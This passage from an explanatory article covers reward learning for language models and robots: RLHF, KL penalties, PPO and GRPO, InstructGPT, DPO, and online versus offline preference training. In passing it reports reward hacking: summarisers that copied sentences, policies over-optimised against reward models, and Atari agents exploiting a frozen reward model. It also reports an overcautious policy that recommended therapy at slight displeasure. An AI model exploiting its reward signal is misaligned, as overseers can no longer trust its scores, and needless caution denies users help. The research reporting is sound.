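A language model can make comparisons too. It receives a question, two candidate answers and an instruction such as "choose the less harmful answer". Its probabilities for replying "A" or "B" become the label. If the probabilities are 80 percent for A and 20 percent for B, the reward model trains on weights of 0.8 and 0.2, whereas a person choosing A would have given weights of 1 and 0.

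In 2022, Anthropic replaced human comparisons about harmfulness with a language model's judgements in a method called constitutional AI. People wrote a list of principles, and the model judged which of two answers followed a given principle better. People still supplied the comparisons about helpfulness. In 2023, Google researchers compared AI and human labels on text summarization. Human evaluators preferred the results of both to those of supervised finetuning alone about 70 percent of the time, and liked the two about equally. Those experiments show that AI labels could already match human ones on an easy task, but they used models that are now several generations old and provide little evidence about how well today's models judge hard tasks.

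For robots, the judge is a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. Yu and colleagues describe two main approaches in their 2025 survey. In one, the model compares images of two behaviours with a description of the task and picks the better one, and a reward model learns from its choices. In the other, the model scores how closely each camera image matches a sentence such as "the drawer is open", and the agent receives that score as its reward at every step, without any comparisons. Some researchers use these models without further training, and others first finetune them on data from the robot's setting. Like human raters, an AI judge that sees only the video can't judge contact force.

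People are still needed when an AI does the judging. They have to write the principles or the task description, and decide which questions and situations the judge will see. They also have to make some comparisons themselves, because there is no other way to check that the judge agrees with them. This check takes far fewer human judgements than training does. A few hundred are enough to estimate the agreement rate to within about five percentage points, even if the judge produces millions of labels.

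### Language models in 2026

Choosing queries carefully has so far done little to reduce the number of judgements needed for language models. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters on comparisons made by AI judges. They compared picking pairs of answers at random with a selective method, which picked the prompts on which the model was least certain and then the pairs of answers that it scored most differently. The selective method had no consistent advantage and took about 20 times as long per round. It did help one model, with 2 billion parameters, that sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained on random pairs.

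Oh and colleagues think random choice does well because a modern model's answers are already varied and relevant. However, they tested only one selection rule, and a rule that prefers pairs with a large difference in score may ask people for judgements the model could have predicted. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proposes a different rule, with a mathematical guarantee on the number of labels that adapts to the problem's difficulty.

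The largest reported saving comes from changing the whole training loop. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model at Google DeepMind and used fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the standard method's results with 200,000. The standard method collected every comparison on answers from the starting model. The new method updated both the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons, so that people would always judge the language model's latest answers. It also used an ensemble to estimate where the reward was uncertain, and used those estimates to choose which answers to compare. Adding a small constant to the training signal prevented the sudden drop in performance that occurred in earlier versions.

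The tenfold saving therefore reflects more than query choice. Asghari and colleagues also extrapolate to a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons. A larger reward model, rather than people, made all the comparisons during training. It had learned from real human feedback and made the comparisons using the Bradley–Terry formula. The learner assumed the same formula, so its assumption about the errors in the comparisons was exactly right. The van-driving experiments suggest that real people's errors will fit the formula less well.

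## How was reward learning adapted to language models?

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and draws one of them. It is therefore already a policy, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. Lambert lists what differs from ordinary reinforcement learning. Set against the 2017 method, the main changes are:

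| | Robots and Atari games | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What labellers compare | Short clips, usually from different situations | Whole answers to the same prompt |
| When the reward arrives | At every step | Once, after the last token |
| What comes next | A situation that depends on the last action | A new prompt from a list, whatever the answer was |
| Discount factor γ | Below 1 | 1, so no discounting |
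| Policy at the start | Random | A model pretrained on large amounts of text |

Two answers to the same prompt are easier to compare fairly than two clips, because neither answer starts from a better position. But a single score for a whole answer doesn't show which parts made it high or low.

The biggest change was to start from a pretrained model. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, generates each token from a vocabulary of 50,257, so a random policy would produce gibberish. Labellers would have no basis for preferring one output to another. A pretrained model already writes fluent text, so human judgements are only needed to steer it towards answers people like, though careless training can destroy that fluency.

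### Turning a language model into a reward model

The last layer of a language model turns its internal numbers into probabilities for the next token. To build a reward model, researchers replace that layer with one that outputs a single number. They feed in a prompt x and an answer y and use the model's output at the last token as the score r(x, y).

They then use the Bradley–Terry model to train the network on comparisons, as in the 2017 method, but with one score per answer instead of a sum of scores over the steps of a clip.

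Because the network starts with a knowledge of language, it can learn fine distinctions from a modest number of comparisons. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tested one such distinction by swapping the roles of the people in a summary. Their larger reward model scored the original summary higher 97 percent of the time. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8. The reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When labellers improved a summary by making it shorter, the model scored the improved version higher only 63 percent of the time, whereas other people preferred it 76 percent of the time.

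### A charge for moving away from the starting model

A reward model is reliable only on text like the text people judged. A policy that can write anything may find strange answers that the reward model scores too highly, much as the new Atari agents exploited the reward model that Ibarz and colleagues had frozen. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues therefore penalized the policy for moving away from its starting model, now called the reference policy.

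They measured the distance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q, it is

KL(P‖Q) = the sum over all y of P(y) × ln(P(y) / Q(y))

The divergence is zero if P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. The order matters because the divergence is weighted by P. With the policy as P and the reference policy as Q, the divergence is large if the policy often gives answers that the reference policy would hardly ever give. Dropping answers increases the divergence less. For example, if the policy dropped answers that make up half of the reference policy's probability and kept the rest in proportion, the divergence would be only ln 2, or about 0.69.

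Training then maximises the average, over prompts and the policy's own answers, of

r(x, y) − β × ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is that probability under the reference policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. This β is unrelated to the earlier β for a judge's reliability. On average, the second term equals β times the KL divergence. The log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the algorithm can apply the penalty token by token even though the score comes only at the end.

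The penalty keeps the policy's output close to text that the reward model can score reliably. It also preserves variety, since a policy that always gave the same answer would incur a large penalty. In some of their tasks, Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to judge only the style of a text and relied on the penalty to keep it coherent.

### The best policy under the penalty

This objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, p(y) is the policy's probability of answer y, and q(y) is the reference policy's.

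1. The objective is the sum over all y of p(y) × [r(y) − β ln(p(y) / q(y))].
2. Since r(y) = β ln(exp(r(y)/β)), the bracket equals −β ln(p(y) / (q(y) exp(r(y)/β))).
3. The products q(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1. Dividing each by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution, p\*(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.
4. In terms of p\*, the objective becomes β ln Z − β KL(p‖p\*).

Z doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when p = p\*. This optimal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

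Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The products are 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, and dividing each by their total of 2.79 gives new probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. At β = 0.5, the new probabilities are 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward | KL | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.5 |
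|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Best for β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 | **1.03** | 1.19 |
| Best for β = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 | 0.85 | **1.31** |
| Always C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 0.39 | 1.20 |

At β = 1, always giving the highest-scoring answer is worse than leaving the model unchanged. Comparisons leave both the zero point and the scale of the rewards ambiguous, but only the scale matters in this formula. A constant added to every reward cancels out in the rescaling, while doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

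Nobody can apply the formula directly to real text, because Z sums over every possible answer. GPT-2's vocabulary allows more than 10¹¹² continuations of 24 tokens. In a small test, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum by drawing many continuations from the reference policy and reweighting them. After training on two million continuations, their policy was still well short of the optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap.

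### Moving the policy towards higher scores

Reinforcement learning approaches the optimum by trial and error. The basic step is the same as in COACH, with an estimated advantage A for each token in place of the trainer's feedback. The early work on language models used a version called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Lambert describes in detail. Each round goes roughly like this:

1. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
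2. Another network, the value model, predicts at every token how much reward is still to come after KL penalties. The difference between the actual result and the prediction gives the token's advantage.
3. The algorithm takes a few gradient steps on the batch, but stops pushing a token once its probability has moved far enough in the intended direction.

In the third step, PPO maximises the smaller of ratio × A and clip(ratio) × A, where A is the token's advantage. The ratio is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy generated the answer, and clip keeps it between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and a token started at 10 percent, PPO stops pushing its probability up above 12 percent when the advantage is positive, and stops pushing it down below 8 percent when the advantage is negative. Clipping limits how far the policy moves on one batch, while the KL penalty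 limits how far it drifts over all of training.

PPO keeps four large networks in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value model. Newer methods drop the value model by drawing several answers to each prompt and comparing their scores. Suppose four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts from each score the average of the other three, so the best answer has an advantage of 6 − 2 = +4 and the worst has 1 − 3.67 = −2.67. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, subtracts the average of all four and divides by their standard deviation, which gives those two answers advantages of +1.60 and −1.07. GRPO also keeps PPO's clipping. Both methods are simpler than PPO, but they give every token in an answer the same advantage.

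### Summarisers that learned to copy

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied this approach to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In two of their tasks, the model had to continue a passage from a book, either cheerfully or with vivid physical description. Labellers picked the best of four continuations, and 5,000 such choices were enough to train a model whose continuations people preferred to the original model's for 88 percent of passages in the cheerful task and 86 percent in the descriptive one. There were no human demonstrations of either style with which to train another model for comparison.

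The penalty kept the text natural even in a run where a bug reversed the sign of the reward. Labellers had been instructed to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, so while the researchers were asleep, the model learned to write only sexually explicit text.

The other two tasks were to summarise news articles and posts from the discussion site Reddit, with 60,000 human labels each. Here people had already written summaries, so the researchers could also train a model to imitate them. Reward learning appeared to win easily:

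| The reward-trained model against | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised finetuning on human summaries | 97% | 80% |
| The human summaries themselves | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The figures are the share of texts for which most labellers preferred the reward-trained model. As the last row suggests, the model had learned to copy, and it lifted whole sentences 71 percent of the time for Reddit and 98 percent for news. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) explains that the researchers had only asked labellers to ensure accuracy, and the labellers preferred copied sentences.

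The copying model's win over supervised finetuning was still partly deserved, because its summaries were more accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset, the copying model was accurate on 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles, and the supervised model on 8 and 19. The supervised model wrote in its own words but often mixed up names and events. But Ziegler and colleagues had wanted the model to summarise rather than copy, and they suspected that some labellers judged summaries by checking for copying because it was quick. Starting reinforcement learning from the supervised model greatly reduced the copying, but the summaries were less accurate and labellers liked them less.

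The labels came in continuously while the model trained, so careless labelling was hard to catch in time. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that it would be better to collect labels in batches and train the policy on a fixed reward model between batches.

### Better summaries, up to a point

Stiennon and colleagues, also at OpenAI, followed that advice a year later. They trained their labellers closely and collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, in large batches. Their models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, and were then trained further with reinforcement learning.

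This time the model didn't just copy. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a supervised model ten times its size. Some of the advantage came from length, because the reward-trained models wrote longer summaries. Length explained about a third of the larger reward-trained model's lead over supervised finetuning, but people still preferred its summaries to the human ones about 65 percent of the time after correcting for length.

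Stiennon and colleagues argue that imitation falls short because supervised finetuning treats an invented fact and a slightly different choice of word as the same sort of error, and rewards the model for reproducing bad human summaries as well as good ones. In *Lecture 10* of his course on training language models, Lambert explains this in terms of KL divergence. Supervised finetuning minimises the divergence in the opposite order, KL(data‖policy), which is large whenever the policy gives a low probability to an example in the data. The policy therefore has to cover all the examples, whereas under a learned reward it can concentrate on the answers that score well.

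However, the human comparisons used to train the reward model took thousands of hours of paid work, while the supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written quickly and for free. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't put the same effort into collecting high-quality demonstrations. Their result shows that learning from careful judges works better than imitating ordinary Reddit users, but a model that imitated well-paid writers might have done much better than the supervised models they tested.

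They also tested what happens when training optimises a policy too much against the reward model. Using an earlier reward model, they trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties and asked labellers to compare the summaries with the human-written ones. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, labellers' ratings fell below the reward model's predictions, and eventually labellers liked the higher-scoring summaries less. A policy trained with too weak a penalty can therefore end up worse than one trained without reinforcement learning.

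### InstructGPT

Summarising is one task, but people ask language models for all sorts of things. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used mostly prompts that OpenAI's customers had typed, such as requests for stories, ideas and answers to questions. About 40 contractors provided the human data. Training GPT-3 into the model they called InstructGPT took three steps:

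1. **Demonstrations.** Labellers wrote good answers, and supervised finetuning trained GPT-3 on these. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. **Reward model.** Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and a 6-billion-parameter reward model learned from the rankings.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** PPO trained the model from step 1 on 31,000 prompts, which needed no human labels, with a KL penalty at every token.

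Ranking nine answers gives 36 comparisons, but each answer appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the comparisons from each ranking at once.

Labellers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 was a weak baseline because it was trained to continue web pages rather than follow instructions. Labellers preferred GPT-3's answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT only 15 percent of the time, or 29 percent when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the desired behaviour.

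The better test compares InstructGPT with GPT-3 after step 1. Supervised finetuning on demonstrations had already clearly improved on prompting, but labellers still preferred InstructGPT about 73 percent of the time. Reward learning therefore added something that 13,000 demonstrations had not. As with the summaries, the comparison didn't hold labour equal, because InstructGPT was trained using the rankings as well as the same demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues didn't test whether labellers could have helped as much by spending all their time writing more answers.

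Reinforcement learning also made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers reversed most of this decline by mixing in ordinary training on GPT-3's original training text.

### Fresh labels every week

At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, kept the reward model up to date as the policy improved. Crowdworkers chatted with models of 52 billion parameters, saw two possible replies at each turn, and chose the more helpful one. The comparisons about helpfulness came in three stages:

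- 44,000 on replies from the starting model;
- 52,000 on replies chosen by best-of-n sampling, usually the best of 16 according to an early reward model;
- 22,000 on replies from models trained by reinforcement learning, which the researchers replaced about once a week for five weeks.

Each time, they trained a new reward model on the old and new comparisons together, and then a new policy. To check that this helped, they trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons from the first stage and another on the same number drawn evenly from all three stages. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second. This shows that judgements of better replies improve a policy more than the same number of judgements of the starting model's replies, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly updates, because the mixture also included the best-of-n replies. Judgements of better replies were also harder to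 predict. The final reward model was right on 74 percent of held-out comparisons from the first stage and 67 percent from the last.

To collect harmlessness data, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the *more* harmful reply. The model therefore learned what to avoid, but saw few examples of a thoughtful response to a harmful request. Some early policies recommended therapy to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. Later that year, in *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic had an AI model make the harmlessness comparisons.

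Bai and colleagues started from a model trained to reply as it would if a set of good example conversations preceded every chat, rather than one finetuned on human demonstrations. This left them without a demonstration-trained model to compare with, so they hired writers to compose ideal replies. Crowdworkers preferred the final model's replies to the writers' 56 percent of the time. The researchers advise caution because many of the writers' prompts were easy.

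The KL penalty hardly mattered in this work. With β = 0.001 and a divergence that was usually below 100, it reduced the reward by less than 0.1 points, and Bai and colleagues thought it might be unnecessary. They also found that, for much of training, the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the divergence, so doubling the gain took about four times the divergence. The three-answer example shows the same pattern, with gains of 0.65 and 1.06 for divergences of 0.32 and 0.92. This happens because, for small changes to the policy, reward grows in proportion to the change, while KL divergence grows in proportion to the square of the change.

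### What is left of the recipe in 2026

Lambert's accounts of more recent models show which parts lasted:

| Part of the 2022 recipe | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Supervised finetuning first | Standard, with far more data. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million examples, mostly written by other models. |
| A reward model built from a language model | Still in use for general preferences. DeepSeek-R1 combined one with automatic checks in its last stage. |
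| Comparisons of the current model's answers | Still in use. Tülu 3 used about a million pairs. |
| PPO with a value model | Simpler methods such as GRPO have replaced it in many projects. |
| Mixing in the original training text | Lambert counts this among the temporary fixes that later models mostly did without. |
| KL penalty | Still the most popular safeguard of its kind, according to Lambert, when the reward comes from human preferences. |

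The KL penalty is disappearing from the training of models that act as agents, such as those that write and run code. GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up learning, and Kimi K3's training method has neither a penalty nor a reference policy. These models learn largely from programs that check their results, which are harder to exploit than a reward model. Lambert and his colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe in their own agent but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. In tasks with dozens of turns, they found a more urgent problem, a growing mismatch between the copy of the model that generates the answers and the copy that is trained on them. Newer algorithms therefore limit the distance between those two copies, but not how far the model moves from its starting point.

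## Can a model be trained on comparisons without a separate reward model?

The 2022 recipe fits a reward model to comparisons and then trains the policy on the reward model's scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. This method, DPO, is a form of supervised learning. It needs no value model, and the policy doesn't have to generate answers during training. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO, and did at least as well at summarising and at replying to single messages.

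### Reading the reward off the policy

DPO starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward:

1. The best policy is π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).
2. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x, y) = β ln(π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x).
3. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain β ln Z(x), so this term cancels.

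The cancellation matters because Z is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute for real text. The remaining term is the logarithm of a ratio of two probabilities, which any language model can compute. In the earlier example with three answers, the rewards were 0, 1 and 2, and ln Z was 1.03 at β = 1. The log-ratios are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, which are the rewards minus the constant ln Z.

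Putting the log-ratios of the policy in training, π, into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

loss = −ln σ(β ln(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β ln(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

Here y_w is the answer the labeller preferred, y_l is the one they rejected, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The quantity β ln(π/π_ref) is called the implicit reward because the policy now also serves as a reward model.

Suppose β = 1. Before training, the policy equals the reference policy, so both log-ratios are 0, the predicted probability of the labeller's choice is 0.5, and the loss is 0.693. After some training, the preferred answer is twice as likely as under the reference policy and the rejected one half as likely.

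- The implicit rewards are ln 2 = 0.693 and ln 0.5 = −0.693.
- Their difference is 1.386, so the predicted probability is 0.8.
- The loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.223.

The next update is proportional to 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so pairs that the policy already orders correctly have less influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model. At β = 0.1, reaching a probability of 0.8 requires the ratio between the two answers' probabilities to change by a factor of about a million. Spread evenly over answers of 200 tokens, this change makes each token in the preferred answer about 3.5 percent more likely and each token in the rejected answer about 3.4 percent less likely.

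The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it would also be 0.223 if the preferred answer had become half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work in which the implicit reward of preferred answers fell during training. When both answers become less likely, the lost probability goes to answers that nobody compared.

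*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two later methods that change the loss. SimPO drops the reference policy to save computation, and KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) shows that even ordinary supervised finetuning is a special case of learning an implicit reward.

### The version for robots

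DPO treats a whole answer as one action with one reward. A clip of a robot contains many actions, and the environment affects the result of each one. To handle this, *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) assumes that people judge clips by regret, as Knox and colleagues had proposed, and so prefer the clip whose actions have the higher total advantage under the best policy.

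If the agent's objective includes a bonus for varied behaviour, weighted by α, the best policy satisfies

A\*(s, a) = α ln π\*(a|s)

The policy's log probabilities can therefore replace the advantages in the choice formula. Suppose α = 1, later steps count as much as earlier ones, and each clip has two steps. If the policy gives the preferred clip's actions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and the rejected clip's actions 0.2 and 0.5, the products are 0.20 and 0.10. The predicted probability of the person's choice is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.10) = 0.67, and training raises it.

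Because the action probabilities in each situation must add up to 1, the method also removes the unknown constant that could make a delivery van drive back and forth forever. On simulated robot-arm tasks with camera images, it matched earlier methods that used reinforcement learning, trained 1.6 times as fast and needed a quarter of the parameters. With more comparisons per clip, it beat them on five of six tasks. It is guaranteed to find the best policy only with unlimited comparisons from people who judge by regret. With limited data, many policies fit the comparisons equally well, including some that favour actions nobody has judged.

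### Why should a reward model help at all?

DPO makes the two-stage method look wasteful. That method computes a reward model from the comparisons, which can lose information about people's preferences but can't add any. Having the policy write new answers doesn't add information either if the same reward model judges them.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, proved that training with and without a separate reward model leads to the same policy under idealised assumptions, mainly that training finds the exact optimum and that the reward model can represent exactly the same reward functions as the policy's log probabilities. Both methods then fit the same model to the same data, and differ only in whether they express it as a reward function or as a policy.

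In practice, training on fresh samples usually works better than training on fixed data. Researchers at Google DeepMind reported a clear advantage for fresh samples in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). Policies trained on them wrote better answers than policies trained on fixed data, but were worse at telling which of two answers was better.

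Earlier comparisons had often changed several things at once, such as using PPO for one route and DPO for the other. Swamy and colleagues removed most of these differences. They trained Pythia models, a family of small open language models, to summarise Reddit posts using the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. Both routes started from the same supervised model and used DPO as the optimiser, with the same settings:

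- **Fixed data.** DPO trained the policy directly on the human comparisons.
- **Fresh samples.** A reward model, built from the same supervised model plus one extra layer, learned from the same comparisons. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on pairs consisting of the best and the worst.

With GPT-4o as the judge, the fresh-sample method was clearly better after the same number of training steps. When the researchers repeated the experiment with smaller shares of the human data, its win rate stayed about 10 to 12 percentage points ahead. A round of fresh samples also improved a policy that DPO had already trained on the fixed data, without any new human judgements. The choice of judge can't fully explain this improvement, because the extra round also improved the policy's score on the training objective.

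### Five explanations that fell short

Swamy and colleagues then examined five possible reasons for the gap:

| Possible explanation | What counted against it |
|---|---|
| Fresh samples are valuable in themselves | The reward model that labels them learned only from the old comparisons, so they contain no new information about preferences. |
| DPO on fixed data doesn't keep the policy close enough to the reference policy | Adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO doesn't close the whole gap, and SimPO performs well without a reference policy. |
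| Fresh samples make optimisation easier | Both routes used the same optimiser. Nearly tripling the training set with fresh samples on extra prompts barely helped. |
| Reward models can make use of a wider range of data | With comparisons only between the supervised model's own summaries, fresh samples still improved the policy trained by DPO. |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers | They did, but they were also better on familiar ones, which still needed explaining. |

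The researchers didn't rule out that these factors contribute. The first objection is the weakest, because fresh samples could make existing information easier to use without adding any. The test with extra prompts only partly addresses this possibility. More fresh samples added little, but the first batch might still have helped in this way.

Separate reward models predicted held-out human choices better than DPO's implicit rewards did, even though both had learned from the same comparisons. The separate models were also better at picking the best of many new summaries.

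### Judging may be easier to learn than producing

Swamy and colleagues favour a sixth explanation, based on what they call the generation–verification gap. In many tasks, recognising a good result is easier than producing one. For instance, a completed Sudoku is easy to check even when the puzzle was hard to solve.

They illustrate the difference with a maze. A reward model only has to learn that a path should reach the exit without going through walls, while a policy has to learn which way to turn at every junction, and comparisons would have to cover all the junctions to teach it that directly. Similarly, a reward model can score a summary after it is finished, but the policy has to choose the first word according to how good the summaries that could follow are likely to be. DPO's implicit reward has to capture this too, because it consists of the policy's word probabilities.

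The explanation also relies on neural networks needing fewer examples to learn simpler functions. The first stage can therefore find a fairly simple reward function that fits the comparisons. In the second stage, reinforcement learning only has to search the policies that are best for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches all policies. Training on fresh samples is a practical way to find the best policy for the simple reward.

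Three findings support this account:

- **Small judges were good enough.** A reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better.
- **The gap nearly disappeared for two-word summaries.** Writing two words requires hardly any planning, so producing should be about as simple as judging. Fresh samples improved the win rate by about 1 point at most.
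- **The gap disappeared when judging was as hard as writing.** The researchers replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score based on how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with one written by a person. A judge would have to know the human summary, and a writer who knew it could just copy it. Fresh samples gave no improvement.

The two-word result may also have occurred because such short summaries leave little room for any method to improve. That explanation is less likely for ROUGE-L, since another pass of ordinary DPO still raised the score slightly. The theory also predicts that the gap will vanish with unlimited comparisons, but it stayed roughly constant at every data size tested. Swamy and colleagues think summarising would need far more data than they had. They may be right, but if so, the experiment couldn't confirm the prediction. All these tests used small models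 and one type of task.

Evidence from other tasks is mixed. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), training on pairwise judgements helped larger models more. The trained model beat its starting version 54.6 percent of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2 percent at 14 billion. This fits earlier findings that the gap between judging and producing answers grows with model size, although larger models may benefit more for other reasons. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites a study that found no gap for a model answering factual questions. That makes sense, since a model that doesn't know a fact usually can't check it either. The paper also cites earlier work in which models seemed better at producing answers than at judging them.

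### A model that could judge but not produce

Razin and colleagues challenged part of this explanation. If implicit rewards are less accurate because the policy must also learn to produce good answers, an implicit reward model should perform poorly whenever good answers are hard to produce. They tested this prediction on Hamiltonian cycles, round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once. Such a route is easy to check but can be extremely hard to find.

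Their implicit reward model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3 percent of the time on new networks, slightly more often than a separate reward model (98.0 percent). Yet the same model never produced a correct route. This is possible because the implicit reward depends on how much an answer's probability has changed. Raising a correct route's probability from one in a billion to ten in a billion gives it an implicit reward of ln 10 ≈ 2.3 at β = 1, but the model will still almost never write it.

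Razin and colleagues instead attribute the problem to the implicit reward's dependence on exact wording. A separate reward model scores an answer from the network's internal representation, which is similar for answers with similar meanings. An implicit reward is a sum over the answer's exact tokens, and making one wording more likely can make another wording of the same idea less likely. In a small test, they trained both kinds of model to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed, using four wordings of each. Both kinds chose correctly every time on those answers. On paraphrases, the separate reward models remained perfect, while the implicit ones chose correctly only about 2 percent of the time.

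The difference was smaller on real data, and it didn't always favour the separate model. These are the average accuracies after training six models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of comparisons between chatbot answers:

| Test | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| New answers from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
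| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

This weakens one piece of Swamy and colleagues' evidence, the lower accuracy of implicit rewards. It doesn't refute their account of why the trained policies differ, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge. Users need a policy that can write good answers, and one that can recognise them may still be unable to write them.

### When either route can win

The proof that both routes reach the same policy assumes that neither the reward model nor the policy is too limited for its job. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when one of them is, still assuming unlimited data:

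| | The policy can represent the best behaviour | The policy can't |
|---|---|---|
| **The reward model can represent the true reward** | Both routes are equally good | A separate reward model is at least as good |
| **The reward model can't** | DPO is at least as good | Either can win |

They checked this with a version of GPT-2. The two-stage route performed better when they froze half of the policy's layers and gave it a perfect reward model. When they instead froze most of the reward model and none of the policy, DPO performed better, even though it too was learning from fresh samples.

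Shi and colleagues found that separate reward models have another advantage when data is limited. If people's preferences depend on only a few features of an answer, a reward model can learn them from fewer comparisons. DPO needs more because its policy also has to learn how each token affects the rest of the answer, which can involve all the features. The researchers proved this only for a simple task with two-token answers, but in their GPT-2 tests, the separate reward model also pulled ahead of DPO as the number of comparisons fell from 9,000 to 1,000. This supports Swamy and colleagues' view that the reward is simpler to learn than the policy.

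### Are fresh samples necessary?

If much of the benefit comes from the reward model, a policy should be able to gain it without generating new answers. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tried this by training a separate preference model and using its predictions to relabel the fixed data. If a labeller chose answer A but the preference model gives A only a 60 percent chance of being chosen, the policy learns from a blend of the label and that prediction, so a doubtful choice counts for less. This method performed about as well as three rounds of DPO on fresh samples and took about 42 percent less training time.

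*Humanline* (2025) also closed the gap without fresh samples, by changing how training clips its updates and refreshes the reference policy. With GRPO, the method matched training on fresh samples and was over six times faster. However, the same reward model scored both the fixed and the fresh answers, and the method didn't work with every fixed dataset.

Fresh samples are more useful if someone judges them, because the new judgements add information. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) showed that as the policy improves, it produces more of the answers that matter for the next improvement, so each batch of comparisons becomes more informative. In their simplified setting, reaching an error of 0.01 takes about twice as many comparisons as reaching 0.1 with fresh samples, but about 100 times as many with samples from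 the starting model. The tenfold saving that Asghari and colleagues reported came from a system that collected new judgements in this way, though it also chose its questions carefully.

### Choosing a route

Cost is the main argument for DPO on fixed data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares the methods as follows:

| Method | Models needed | Training data | Computing cost | Stability |
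|---|---|---|---|---|
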